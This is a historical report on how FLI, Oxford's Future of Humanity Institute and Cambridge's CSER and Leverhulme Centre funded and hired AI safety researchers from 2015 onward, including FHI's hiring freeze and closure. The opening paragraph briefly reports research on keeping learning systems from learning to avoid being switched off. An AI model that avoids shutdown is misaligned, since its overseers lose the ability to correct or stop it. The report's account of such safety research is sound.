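Some of the papers dealt directly with keeping control of advanced AI. Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind looked for a way to stop systems that learn by trial and error from learning to avoid being switched off. Their solution was to make the system ignore interruptions when it learned from its experience. Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley studied a machine that is supposed to help a person but has incomplete information about what the person wants. In their model, the person and the machine work together towards the person's goal, which the machine has to learn along the way.

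FLI reported 43 "published, peer-reviewed papers", but the list at the back of the same report includes a technical report by Bostrom, a working paper by MIRI's researchers and one paper with no place of publication. About half of the 37 award holders have a paper on the list, and six of the papers came from MIRI's $250,000 project. Some of the award holders without a paper had grants for conferences, and others had not yet had time to produce one, as most projects had been running for little more than a year.

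More importantly, the total does not measure how many of these papers would have appeared without the grants. Owain Evans of Oxford and two co-authors released a preprint in December 2015, three months after the money arrived, so they had probably begun the research earlier. FLI's list of talks by grantees includes several from April to June 2015, before FLI had announced the awards. The total also does not measure how many people the grants employed, because many of the papers have three or more authors, some of whom had other sources of income.

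### The end of the grants and FLI's later programmes

*Grants Timeline* (Kumar, 2016) gives 31 August 2016 as the end date for one-year grants and 31 August 2018 for the longer ones. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) arranged for a second round to start on 1 September 2018, and Open Philanthropy gave it $100,000 in 2017, mainly to cover the cost of running another competition. FLI's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* again offered funding for up to three years.

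The Future of Life Institute's *FLI July 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced $2 million for ten winners in this round, less than a third of what FLI had awarded in 2015. Farquhar had worried that academic funding would fall sharply in 2018, and in this programme it did, although other funders had grown in the meantime. The average award rose from about $145,000 in the first round, excluding the award to Bostrom's centre, to $200,000. FLI also narrowed the subject from almost any way of making AI more beneficial to research on artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with abilities as broad as a human's.

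Musk's original pledge funded both rounds, according to the Future of Life Institute (2018). His share of the first round was limited to $6 million, so the two rounds together used at most $8 million of the $10 million he pledged.

In 2021 FLI announced a much larger programme of $25 million over several years, which Tegmark and two colleagues presented on its podcast. The programme included fellowships for doctoral students and postdocs, who still needed a supervisor but not one with a grant to spend. In 2015 a young researcher at a university usually depended on a professor who had won an award and chose to spend it on a salary.

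FLI now lists the 2015 and 2018 programmes as completed. Volunteers did nearly all of FLI's work in 2015. By 2026 it had more than 35 full-time staff and was still running grant programmes.

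## Oxford: research fellowships at the Future of Humanity Institute

FHI was looking for another AI safety researcher before FLI had awarded any grants. *Research position on AI at Future of Humanity Institute* (Dewey, 2015), posted to an online discussion group on 15 April, advertised a two-year fellowship on the long-term safety of machine intelligence, with a salary of £30,434 to £37,394. Applicants needed a good bachelor's degree in mathematics, computer science, statistics or a similar subject. FHI preferred but did not require a doctorate and expertise in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Applications closed on 27 April, and FHI hoped the new fellow could start on 1 June.

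It is not clear who got the job. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* (2016), Stuart Armstrong and Owain Evans were research fellows in AI safety the following year. But Armstrong had been at FHI since 2011, and the institute did not connect Evans's post with this advertisement.

Oxford had to advertise at least one of its new posts twice because the first advertisement produced nobody suitable. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, mentioned this in an appeal for candidates, which survives as the Lifeboat Foundation's *If you’re an “AI safety lurker,” now would be a good time*. People he had spoken to, including some at Oxford, expected it to be hard to fill the field's new jobs with candidates they already knew.

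Muehlhauser did not identify the post. It may have been the April fellowship, because FHI advertised for a technical AI safety researcher again that December. But the December post was funded from a different source, and FHI could also have repeated one of its December advertisements early in 2016. When Muehlhauser wrote, Oxford's vacancies were already open and others at Cambridge, Imperial College London and Berkeley were still to come, which fits either explanation. If he meant the April post, the short notice may have been part of the problem.

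### Two grants for new posts

That summer, FLI funded a larger round of hiring by awarding Bostrom $1.5 million for SAIRC, his joint centre with Cambridge. *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016) reproduces his proposal, in which he planned to develop policies for governments and companies to adopt before AI exceeded human abilities in most areas. He argued that policies for earlier technologies, such as nuclear fission, had often come only after the technologies were in use. Safety measures for superintelligent AI might take decades to put in place, so he wanted to design and test them in advance.

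The award averaged $500,000 a year over three years. At the earlier estimate of $85,000 a year to employ a postdoc, that would have paid for nearly six postdocs if the two universities had spent it on nothing else. According to Sandberg, FHI's researchers won $1.8 million in the competition altogether, so SAIRC accounted for most of that total.

In August 2015 Bostrom also won €2 million from the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of academic research. The Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015) described a project to replace the precautionary principle, which says people should hold back from a possibly dangerous technology until scientists have settled whether it is safe. Bostrom thought that settling the question can itself be dangerous, as when biologists make a virus more infectious to study the threat it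 might pose. He also thought that many decisions depend less on the remaining scientific questions than on moral ones, such as how much the present generation owes to future ones.

The project was to develop methods for making decisions when both the facts and the ethics are uncertain. When it announced the grant, the Future of Humanity Institute said it planned to borrow from voting theory, the mathematical study of how to combine the preferences of many voters, to help deal with disagreement between moral views. The team would then apply its methods to three case studies: geoengineering, biotechnology that could be used as a weapon, and machine intelligence. Much of the project was ordinary philosophy and decision theory rather than work specific to AI.

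For FHI, the ERC grant was also a sign of academic approval from a funder with no particular interest in AI risk. CORDIS, the European Union's research database, lists the project under the 2014 funding call, so Bostrom probably applied before Musk's gift to FLI.

### The fellowships of December 2015

In December 2015 FHI advertised four research fellowships together, with a deadline of noon on 6 January. Three belonged to SAIRC and the other to the ERC project:

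| Post | Work | Background |
|---|---|---|
| AI (SAIRC) | Ways of keeping advanced AI under control | Computer science, mathematics or statistics |
| AI policy (SAIRC) | Social, economic and strategic effects of future technologies, and possible policies | Economics, political science, other social science or risk analysis |
| AI strategy (SAIRC) | Technologies that do not yet exist but could affect the development of AI | Open, with science, technology or philosophy as examples |
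| Catastrophic risk (ERC) | How to make decisions about existential risks under great uncertainty | A generalist able to combine philosophy with mathematics or economics |

The technical post was more demanding than the one FHI had advertised in April. Its holder had to understand the latest machine learning research in universities and companies, know the main groups doing it, and improve on existing proposals for controlling advanced AI. Few people in 2015 had all of this knowledge. FHI therefore encouraged very strong mathematicians and machine learning researchers to apply even if they had no experience of AI safety, as long as they were willing to switch to it.

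FHI normally expected successful candidates to have finished a doctorate by the time they started, but it would make exceptions for particularly promising people. The institute, which regarded recruitment as its main bottleneck, edited the advertisement to make the exceptions clear after readers asked why it wanted only postdocs. One reader pointed out that MIRI employed researchers without graduate degrees.

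### The people FHI hired in 2016

By that summer, about a year after FLI awarded the money, the Future of Humanity Institute had filled two of the four posts. It announced that Jan Leike would be its machine learning research fellow and Miles Brundage its policy research fellow.

Leike had written his doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring it rewards. At FHI he worked with researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind on what such a system might do when nobody is supervising it and the rewards become rare or stop. He also won the prize for best student paper at a leading conference on uncertainty in AI. He thus closely fit the advertisement's description of a strong machine learning researcher, although he was not completely new to the field, having written a paper with two MIRI researchers on an old problem in game theory.

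Brundage benefited from the exception to the doctorate requirement, as he was still a doctoral student at Arizona State University, where he studied the social side of science and technology. His first projects at FHI were to model and simulate the effects of different AI policies and to organise a workshop at which people from the field would test policies against possible futures.

Leike was at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) for less than a year. By the time FHI wrote its review of 2016, he had moved to DeepMind, although he remained an FHI research associate, an unpaid or part-time role. FHI already had close ties to the company. Researchers from the two organisations met every week and held a joint seminar every month, alternating between Oxford and London, so a fellow who wanted to move would have known his future colleagues well.

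In *The Misfit Prodigy*, Ough (2025) credited Leike and Paul Christiano, a research associate of FHI, with helping to create reinforcement learning from human feedback after their time there. In this method, people judge a system's outputs and the system learns to produce more of what they prefer. Companies later used it to train the large language models behind chatbots. Leike went on to lead alignment research at OpenAI and then joined Anthropic. FHI therefore helped launch an important career in AI safety, but Leike did most of his work in the field at companies.

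Brundage stayed longer. In February 2017 he helped run a SAIRC workshop on how criminals, governments and others might misuse AI, which led to a widely read report the next year. He was its first author and Shahar Avin of CSER was its second, so the report was also a product of the partnership between Oxford and Cambridge. Brundage moved to OpenAI in 2018 and worked on policy there until 2024.

FHI's existing staff did much of SAIRC's early work. The three publications that Kumar listed for the award all date from April 2016. Bostrom wrote about whether AI developers should share their research openly, Toby Ord drew lessons from the development of the atomic bomb, and Armstrong co-wrote the paper on interruptible systems. With a centre grant, a group like FHI could start work immediately, even when new fellows took a year to arrive.

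The outcome of the other two searches is harder to trace. FHI listed no AI strategy fellow and no ERC fellow among its recruits for 2016. It did hire Piers Millett, a former United Nations official, but for biotechnology policy work supported by Open Philanthropy. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4* credits the ERC project's work in 2020 and 2021 to Bostrom, Sandberg, Ord, Eric Drexler and Owen Cotton-Barratt, all of whom had worked with FHI before the advertisement appeared. By then the team had dropped geoengineering as a case study and replaced it with information hazards, the possible dangers of spreading true information. Some of the ERC money may have paid for existing researchers, or FHI may have appointed someone later.

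The review of 2016 reported that FHI had grown by one third, to about 24 people, which implies about 18 the year before. The total included research associates and support staff, so Leike may still have been counted after he left for DeepMind. The review named seven people FHI had hired that year and three who had left, a net gain of only four. Of the seven, Leike, Brundage and Carrick Flynn, a project manager who worked on the global politics of AI, worked mainly on AI. Two others, William MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, came to set up a separate centre for research on effective altruism.

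### More money and more people

At the end of 2016, FHI was recruiting an international relations specialist from a leading American university. Allan Dafoe of Yale joined in 2017 and founded the Governance of AI Program, which grew out of SAIRC and became FHI's largest team. FLI's centre grant therefore led to something much larger in AI governance than the posts it originally funded.

Open Philanthropy then became FHI's main funder. In 2017 it gave £1,620,452, mainly for reserves and new hires. A grant of £13.3 million followed in 2018. According to Sandberg, the donation behind it was the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. If a postdoc cost a little over £60,000 a year with overheads, the grant would have paid for 40 postdocs for about five years.

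FHI used its new freedom partly to train people. It had plenty of applicants for its jobs, but Sandberg recalled that many were too narrowly focused and had little interest in connecting their work with other people's. In 2018 the institute started scholarships for doctoral students across the university and the Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years to learn and explore.

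The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) also changed its advertisements. In 2018 it advertised another two-year post in technical AI safety, asking for a bachelor's or master's degree and some experience of contributing to publications in machine learning or a related field. It offered mentoring to successful candidates without a background in AI safety. Three other FHI researchers were working on the subject by then, so a newcomer could learn from colleagues more easily than in 2015.

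Just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff, as well as interns and visitors, and had run out of desk space.

### The hiring freeze

Sandberg reported that the faculty barred FHI from hiring or raising money starting in 2020. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* dates the start of the hiring freeze to late 2020. A former employee who posted as jtm on the Effective Altruism Forum received a job offer from FHI in late 2020 and did not start until October 2021. The Research Scholars Programme tried to recruit a new group in January 2021 but could not. The freeze therefore probably took effect around the end of 2020, though people who already had offers could still join.

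Open Philanthropy recommended another large grant for the Research Scholars Programme in April 2021, but the programme still could not take anyone on, so lack of money does not explain FHI's halt in hiring. The Global Priorities Institute, the research centre that Greaves led, went on hiring, even though it belonged to the same faculty, used the same offices and had some of the same funders. The halt was therefore not simply part of Oxford's response to the pandemic, which was the explanation another user of the forum suggested, and a shortage of administrators in the faculty is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. jtm had little access to FHI's management, but did not need inside information to compare the two institutes.

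FHI's short contracts made the freeze much more damaging. An institute of 40 people on two- or three-year contracts has to make 13 to 20 appointments or renewals a year to stay the same size. FHI had relied on recruits to replace the many researchers whose contracts it did not extend. When it could no longer recruit, it lost most of its junior staff and several of its team leaders.

The restrictions also affected research. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2018, led a project to forecast the spread of COVID-19 and wanted to expand it worldwide. A donor offered funding, but Ough found that FHI could not easily receive the money through the university, partly because Kulveit needed to pay outside software engineers, and he never expanded the project. In 2021 the Governance of AI Program left Oxford to escape the faculty's rules and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

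In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

### How FHI and Oxford explained the closure

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Bostrom thought the two organisations had incompatible ideas about hiring. He told Ough that the faculty would appoint someone to teach ancient philosophy and look for a replacement when that person retired 40 years later. FHI wanted to hire quickly and change its subjects as the world changed. Niel Bowerman, its assistant director from 2015 to 2017, added that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that might improve the world.

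Former staff also criticised FHI. Sandberg admitted that it had put too little effort into its relationship with the faculty and had made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of the university. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked there before helping to set up CSER, thought FHI had badly harmed itself by being uncooperative. Many of the offences were trivial, such as staff travelling without risk assessments, or the faculty having to pay the monthly charges on a SIM card that FHI had bought for a visitor and forgotten to cancel.

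Some attempts to repair the relationship made things worse. At FHI's request, Open Philanthropy asked the university's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, and staff told Ough that this was badly received. Cotton-Barratt, who had created the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. In his letter to Bostrom, he argued that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Someone passed the letter to the faculty, and Bostrom believed this had set FHI back by about a year. He later wished he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

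These accounts come almost entirely from people who worked at FHI, and they disagreed about how much of the blame belonged to the institute. Oxford has said much less. In *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, the student newspaper Cherwell's report on the closure, a university spokesperson called it a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers for their contribution. The university told the Oxford Times that it regularly considered the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI as a result. It expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. When Ough sent the university detailed questions, it replied only with its general statement about the closure. The chair of the faculty, who had taken over in 2018, declined an interview.

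Oxford has not publicly explained why the faculty imposed the freeze. The faculty also formally reviewed FHI in early 2022, but jtm never learned the outcome. Sandberg did not say how much of the £13.3 million grant was unspent or what became of that money.

Cherwell also recalled two scandals. In December 2022, police arrested Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent supporter of effective altruism, over a multibillion-dollar fraud. In early 2023, a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public, and he apologised for it. Neither scandal can have caused the freeze, which began around the end of 2020. They may have influenced the later decision on contracts, but Oxford has not given them as a reason.

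### Where the work continued

The freeze was one of several reasons people left. jtm went part-time and then resigned to work for an organisation with a clearer strategy and better management. jtm also worried about FHI's reputation. Others had spent most of their careers at FHI, and Ord, Sandberg and Drexler stayed until the end.

Owain Evans, one of FHI's technical fellows in 2016, now runs Truthful AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley. He still has a university affiliation, with CHAI. Evans advertised fellowships at Truthful AI for January 2026 and expected some to become full-time jobs.

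## Cambridge: the first posts at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

The founders of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge announced it in November 2012, but it did not hire its first researchers until 2015. FHI had been at Oxford for ten years when it advertised its fellowships that year.

### Nearly three years without researchers

CSER grew out of concern about AI. In 2011 Huw Price, a Cambridge philosophy professor, shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, the investor who later paid for FLI's conference in Puerto Rico. Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer, according to The National's *Real guardians of the galaxy*. Price had never met anyone in the software business who took the danger so seriously. He began to think about other ways technology might destroy humanity, and recruited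 the astronomer Martin Rees as the third founder.

The founders announced the centre before they had premises or long-term funding, as *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk* acknowledged about nine months later. Tallinn's seed money paid for lectures, workshops and grant-writing, and for part of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's time while he was still working at FHI. CRASSH, Cambridge's research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities, agreed to house CSER.

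In January 2013, Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta led a bid to the European Research Council for a five-year project that would pay for researchers. CSER expected to hire a full team in the spring of 2014 if the bid succeeded. CSER reported that the council ranked the proposal highly but turned it down in the final round. Two smaller donors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz, then helped pay for another year of workshops and fundraising. The first postdoc did not arrive until September 2015, about 18 months later than planned.

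### The grants and the two rounds of hiring

CSER's main grant came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which has a broad interest in science. According to its *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, the foundation awarded Cambridge $2,744,668 for a project that Price would direct from 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2018. That is about $915,000 a year, which would have paid for nearly 11 postdocs at the earlier estimate of $85,000 each if the university had spent it on nothing else. The project was to develop general ways of assessing and managing the dangers of new technologies, with AI and biotechnology as examples. CSER and FHI also shared FLI's grant for SAIRC, their joint centre.

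Recruitment began before either grant started. On 22 March 2015 CSER advertised up to four postdocs for a two-year project called Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk, without naming the funder. The project had research ready to begin on how to judge the importance of preventing extreme risks, how to spot new ones early, and how to encourage responsible innovation. Applicants could also propose something else. Each had to have a doctorate by the start date and submit a research proposal of up to 1,500 words.

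CSER appointed three people. Shahar Avin, who had studied the philosophy of science at Cambridge, came from Google in September. Yang Liu, a specialist in logic and decision theory, arrived from Columbia University in October. Bonnie Wintle, who worked at an Australian biosecurity centre on methods for identifying future threats, was due to start in February 2016, more than ten months after the advertisement appeared.

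The second round opened on 5 October, four days after the Templeton project began. CSER's *Four new positions at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (2015) described three research posts and an academic project manager. One researcher would study how to weigh small chances of disaster against other priorities. Another would ask whether the habits of scientists made them bad at managing extreme risks, and the third would work on responsible innovation. CSER had promised these posts to its funder, so it could not shape them around the applicants as freely as it had in March. It did widen the requirements slightly by accepting equivalent experience in government, industry or a think tank instead of a doctorate.

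The new researchers could start in January 2016 at the earliest, three months into the three-year grant. CSER's advertisement for the post on weighing risks, *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*, guaranteed funding only until 30 September 2018. A researcher who started in January therefore had at most 33 months of funding.

CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016) reported that the centre had grown from one researcher in September 2015 to eight in August 2016. It named seven recruits:

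| Researcher | Subject in summer 2016 |
|---|---|
| Shahar Avin | Classifying the ways in which a global catastrophe could happen |
| Yang Liu | Decision theory for advanced AI |
| Bonnie Wintle | Identifying future catastrophic risks |
| Catherine Rhodes | Governance of biotechnology, and managing the centre's projects |
| Julius Weitzdörfer | Law and governance of catastrophic risk |
| SJ Beard | Ethics of population size and future generations |
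| Adrian Currie | Extreme risk and the culture of science |

The total of eight presumably includes either Price or Ó hÉigeartaigh, who by then was CSER's full-time executive director. The last four people in the table probably filled the October posts, judging by their subjects. An eighth recruit, Tatsuya Amano, was about to start work on environmental risks. CSER came fairly close to the nine or ten postdocs it had hoped to have by 2016.

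### Where the candidates came from

Ó hÉigeartaigh looked for people outside the groups that already studied existential risk. In March 2015 he argued that people in some academic disciplines had heard little about the subject, partly because the field's founders happened to come from other ones. These people might have useful skills but not know that the jobs existed.

He described the search that June in a comment under *One week left for CSER researcher applications* (Sean OH and Ryan, 2015), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. He had used the usual academic job boards and emailed the 10 to 20 leading departments in each of the most relevant fields. CSER's advisers and other existential risk organisations passed the advertisement on, and volunteers posted it online. He also asked small research centres and individual authors who did good work on subjects such as risk, forecasting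 and international security to recommend people. He then wrote to the people they recommended and asked them for recommendations too.

One of these chains started with Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. Tetlock and others put Ó hÉigeartaigh in touch with the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research group, whose members directed him to other centres. Eventually he reached the director of the Australian biosecurity centre, whom he had never heard of. A strong applicant came from that centre, almost certainly Wintle, who worked there and had taken part in the Good Judgment Project.

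Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the ten best candidates came in about equal numbers from three groups: the existential risk community, people who had seen the job boards or departmental emails, and people he had reached through the specialist centres. He also believed everyone CSER hired was new to existential risk. If he was right, an advertisement that circulated only within the community might not have reached six or seven of the ten best candidates, or anyone who was hired.

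This is one organiser's recollection of ten applicants, given before CSER had completed the appointments. It is still good evidence that the community was too small to recruit from alone, because the unfamiliar candidates had to compete with familiar ones before the same panel. The search also helped Oxford, because CSER and FHI recommended applicants to each other. Someone who was wrong for one could be a leading candidate for the other.

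CSER's method would have been less useful for the technical post that FHI was trying to fill, because very few people had the knowledge that post required. A moral philosopher or an expert in forecasting could do most of what CSER wanted with skills they already had. Ó hÉigeartaigh said CSER had found enough strong candidates "on this occasion", but he would not conclude that talent was plentiful, even for CSER's own posts.

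The search also took a great deal of work, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had little support, did not expect to have time to recruit so heavily again. When the October round opened, he was already asking the effective altruism community to help publicise it, because finding people was hard for such a small team.

### Too few administrators

In October 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh called the academic project manager "our biggest bottleneck". The job combined research with coordinating the other projects, raising money and dealing with policymakers. CSER could pay for the post through the Templeton project because the job was partly academic, but most of its grants did not cover operations staff (administration, communications, fundraising and project management).

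Ten months later, CSER was still short of staff. Rhodes was managing projects alongside her own research, and the centre was looking for another project manager and an administrator. It had enough money for most of its planned research until mid-2018, and its priority for new donations was operations staff. Ó hÉigeartaigh apologised to supporters for communicating badly during a year in which he had been setting up projects.

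Restricting a grant to research assures the donor that the money will not be spent on administration, but at CSER it also meant that the director did much of the administrative work himself. Each new postdoc added to that work, which took time from his other duties, including the kind of recruiting that had found Wintle. CSER was still filling out its administrative staff in late 2018, when it recruited an administrator from the vice-chancellor's office and an academic programme manager.

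The grants also determined the researchers' fields. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in 2016 that CSER's first successful applications had leaned heavily towards philosophy and social science, partly because of the centre's leadership and reputation. Price was a philosopher, and the centre belonged to an institute for the humanities. Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted later grants to pay for more scientists and technologists, but the money CSER had was already committed.

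### How much of the hiring was for AI

Neither of CSER's recruitment rounds included a post specifically on AI, and Liu was the only one of the seven recruits who worked mainly on the subject in 2016. CSER hoped that Liu would connect MIRI's research on how an advanced machine should make decisions with the work of academic philosophers. Two of the ten research priorities that CSER listed that summer were about AI: the decision theory on which Liu worked with Price, and a new working group on how to recognise milestones in AI's progress.

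Farquhar's estimates of AI safety spending had no separate entry for CSER, but this made almost no difference to his total for 2016. Liu's post, at $85,000, would have added about 1%. An average year of the Templeton grant would have added 14%, but most of that money was for research on other risks.

The balance shifted a little toward AI as people's interests developed. Avin first studied catastrophes in general but became a lead author of the 2018 report on the misuse of AI. By early 2019 he had run more than a dozen exercises in which participants, some of them from leading AI companies, acted out possible futures for the technology, according to CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report*. Two of the seven original recruits were then working largely on AI.

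CSER planned to do more, mostly through the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a separate centre it had helped create. It was also considering one more postdoc of its own in 2016, to work on AI strategy or on forecasting AI's progress, but would hire only if it found a suitable person.

### After the first grants ended

CSER's existing funding was due to end in September 2018. In March, the Isaac Newton Trust awarded the centre £668,145 over five years towards salaries (*Grants awarded at the March 2018 meeting*, 2018). This is about £134,000 a year, or roughly two postdocs with overheads. Templeton also supported a second project, and in *Fundraising Success* CSER thanked at least six other donors, including FLI, for helping to fund its next phase. Together, this support kept the centre running after its first grants ended.

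Some of the first researchers left around this time. Currie, whose post Templeton had funded, became a lecturer in philosophy at the University of Exeter in September 2018, the month the grant ended. He continued to collaborate with CSER, where he had edited a special issue of the journal *Futures* with fifteen papers on catastrophic risk. Amano would leave the following January for a research fellowship at the University of Queensland, according to CSER. Both came from established disciplines with their own job markets, so two or three years at CSER had not cut them off from an academic career.

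Beard, Liu, Avin, Rhodes and Weitzdörfer were still involved in CSER's work in 2019. In August 2026 a Cambridge directory page from the Centre for Science and Policy, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, still listed Beard as academic programme manager and Rhodes as an affiliate, though the directory is not entirely up to date, as it also includes a visitor from 2018. Ó hÉigeartaigh became co-director and then an affiliate, and leads an AI programme that CSER shares with the Leverhulme centre.

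In 2023 CSER became part of Cambridge's new Institute for Technology and Humanity, and the historian Matthew Connelly arrived as director that July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023), which records a grant of $1 million, CSER could afford his five-year position only because of the institute's support. Fifteen months later, the university was looking for a new director, initially for one year. The University of Cambridge's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) does not explain the vacancy, but lists securing the centre's long-term place in the university among the director's duties. S. M. Amadae was the director by 2025.

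CSER has gained teaching posts, but those Cambridge advertised from 2024 to 2026 were not permanent. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor* (2024) offered two four-year contracts to design and lead a new master's course in global risk and resilience, with the first students due in October 2025. Candidates could specialise in AI or one of many other subjects, including food security, volcanoes and nuclear weapons.

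That December the university advertised another assistant professorship, with a salary of £47,389 to £59,966. The new lecturer would start by September 2026 and help to teach the course. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)* guaranteed funding for only three years initially, the same length as the Templeton grant in 2015. Because the course needs teachers every year, Cambridge has a stronger reason to renew these posts than it had for the first postdocs. In July 2026 it was also seeking a teaching associate for the course, again on a fixed-term contract.

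## The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

Two months after CSER advertised its second round of posts, the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research, awarded Cambridge £10 million for a new centre on the future of AI. The grant was to last ten years, more than three times as long as FLI's grant for SAIRC or CSER's grant from Templeton.

### How Cambridge won the grant

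On 10 December 2014 the Trust invited each British university to propose one research centre, for up to £10 million over ten years. It had not set out to fund research on AI. It wanted realistic plans for "disruptive thinking" that might establish or reshape a field, and it would not fund a centre if an equivalent existed anywhere in the world. *Picking Winners* (2015), by a research manager at one of the universities, describes how that university chose its proposal. The manager gave academics six weeks to submit three-page outlines. Ten groups did so, and a panel drawn from several faculties had to compare their unrelated subjects and choose one.

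These rules suited a subject that had no departments of its own. They also gave the bidders a reason to propose something different from FHI and CSER. According to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), staff at CSER and at CRASSH, the humanities centre that housed CSER, developed the proposal, but the new centre would be separate. Trinity College Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures* reported that the Trust chose it as one of four winners. Like Bostrom's ERC grant, the award came from outside the field, and this time the subject had to compete with all other academic research.

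Huw Price, the philosopher who had co-founded CSER, became director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). His deputy was Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor of machine learning. The leads at the three partner universities were Bostrom at Oxford, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London, and Stuart Russell at Berkeley.

### What £10 million could pay for

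In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) expected about ten new postdocs across several disciplines and all four universities, but did not say how many each university would get.

The grant averaged £1 million a year. If a postdoc cost about £60,000 a year with overheads, as estimated earlier, ten would have cost £600,000. That would have left £400,000 a year for an executive director, senior researchers, students and events.

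The postdocs probably cost the grant less than that, because the Leverhulme Trust does not pay overheads. Oxford Law Faculty's *Leverhulme Research Centres 2018 funding round* sets out the terms for the Trust's next competition. The host university had to provide the offices, and at least 75% of the money had to go on research staff, including research students and replacement teaching for professors. If the same rule applied to the first round, CFI had to spend at least £750,000 a year on research staff, enough for 12 postdocs even at £60,000 each.

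The grant could keep about ten posts filled for the whole decade, which comes to 100 years of work, or 33 three-year contracts. Employing ten postdocs for a single three-year term would have used only £1.8 million.

### Sixteen months before the first postdocs

Cambridge announced the grant on 3 December 2015, and Ó hÉigeartaigh expected most research posts to begin in April 2017. The wait was long mainly because the centre planned to hire in sequence:

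| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | Cambridge announces the grant |
| July 2016 | Cambridge names the executive director |
| October 2016 | The centre opens and advertises a postdoc |
| November 2016 to February 2017 | The centre advertises further postdocs |
| April 2017 | Earliest expected start for most researchers |

The first priority was an executive director, who was to start in October 2016. Filling that post alone took up ten of the sixteen months. The University of Cambridge's *Award winning writer will oversee Artificial Intelligence research collaboration* (2016) announced the choice of Stephen Cave on 4 July, seven months after the grant. Cave had a Cambridge doctorate in philosophy and had written about the future of AI. According to the University of Cambridge, he had also been a British diplomat and had overseen international negotiations, which was useful experience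 for coordinating four universities.

An ordinary academic search takes about five months, and only six months remained. CFI advertised a postdoc in October 2016, so April was a realistic date for that post but not for all the others.

If Cambridge had advertised for postdocs in January 2016, while it was looking for a director, the first might have started that June, ten months earlier than they did. But they would have arrived before the director, Cave, and he would have had less say in choosing them. CSER's small staff, who had written the bid, were also busy filling CSER's own posts.

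Some researchers had to wait more than sixteen months after the announcement to start work. *Cambridge Postdoc Job* (2017) advertised a post on AI policy on 13 February, so on the usual timetable the job would have begun in about July. Another post allowed any start date up to October 2017, 22 months after the announcement.

### The posts in Cambridge and at the partner universities

Cambridge advertised at least five research posts in the centre's first hiring round:

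| Post | Date | Subject or background |
|---|---|---|
| Senior research associate | To start in October 2016 | Any relevant specialism, with enough technical skill to work with computer scientists |
| Human and nonhuman intelligence | Advertised October 2016 | The study of intelligence |
| Trust and transparency | Advertised November 2016 | AI, jointly with Cambridge's Machine Learning Group |
| Agents and persons | To start April to October 2017 | Philosophy of mind, personal identity, cognitive science |
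| Policy and responsible innovation | Advertised February 2017 | Politics, law, economics, computer science, studies of science and technology |

The last four were postdocs, so Cambridge had at least four of the ten or so that Ó hÉigeartaigh had promised. The senior post may have been in addition to the ten. The University of Cambridge advertised it to start on 1 October 2016, so the centre hoped to have one researcher in place six months before the others.

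None of the four postdoctoral posts had catastrophic risk in its title. The policy project came closest to the subject because it was to examine the prospects for making AI safe and beneficial, according to *Job Opportunity*, Columbia University's copy of the advertisement. *Research Associate* states that applicants for that post could offer equivalent experience instead of a doctorate.

Henry Shevlin, a philosopher who studies consciousness and the mental abilities of AI, came to Cambridge in 2017. He later helped run the centre's programme on kinds of intelligence, so he may have filled the post on human and nonhuman intelligence.

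The centre had ten projects by the time Price described it to fellow philosophers of science in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. Most employed at least one postdoc, so there were at least six in total, which is consistent with the original plan. Most projects also involved more than one institution, so the number of people employed at each university is only a rough guide to where the research took place.

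The grant's effect on the partner universities is harder to assess. When it was announced, Bostrom said it would let FHI expand its research considerably (Oxford Martin School, *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence*, 2015). But FHI soon had far more money from other sources. Its 2018 grant from Open Philanthropy alone was larger than the Leverhulme grant to all four universities. CFI still named Oxford as a partner in early 2023, but its staff page now mentions only Imperial and Berkeley, probably because FHI closed in 2024.

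Dorian Peters, a designer who studies how technology affects wellbeing, was an associate director of CFI in 2023 and spent two days a week at Imperial, where she introduced the centre's ideas to engineers. At Berkeley, Russell was also setting up his own centre. CFI's staff page now lists two leads for Imperial and one for Berkeley, while the core of the centre is in Cambridge.

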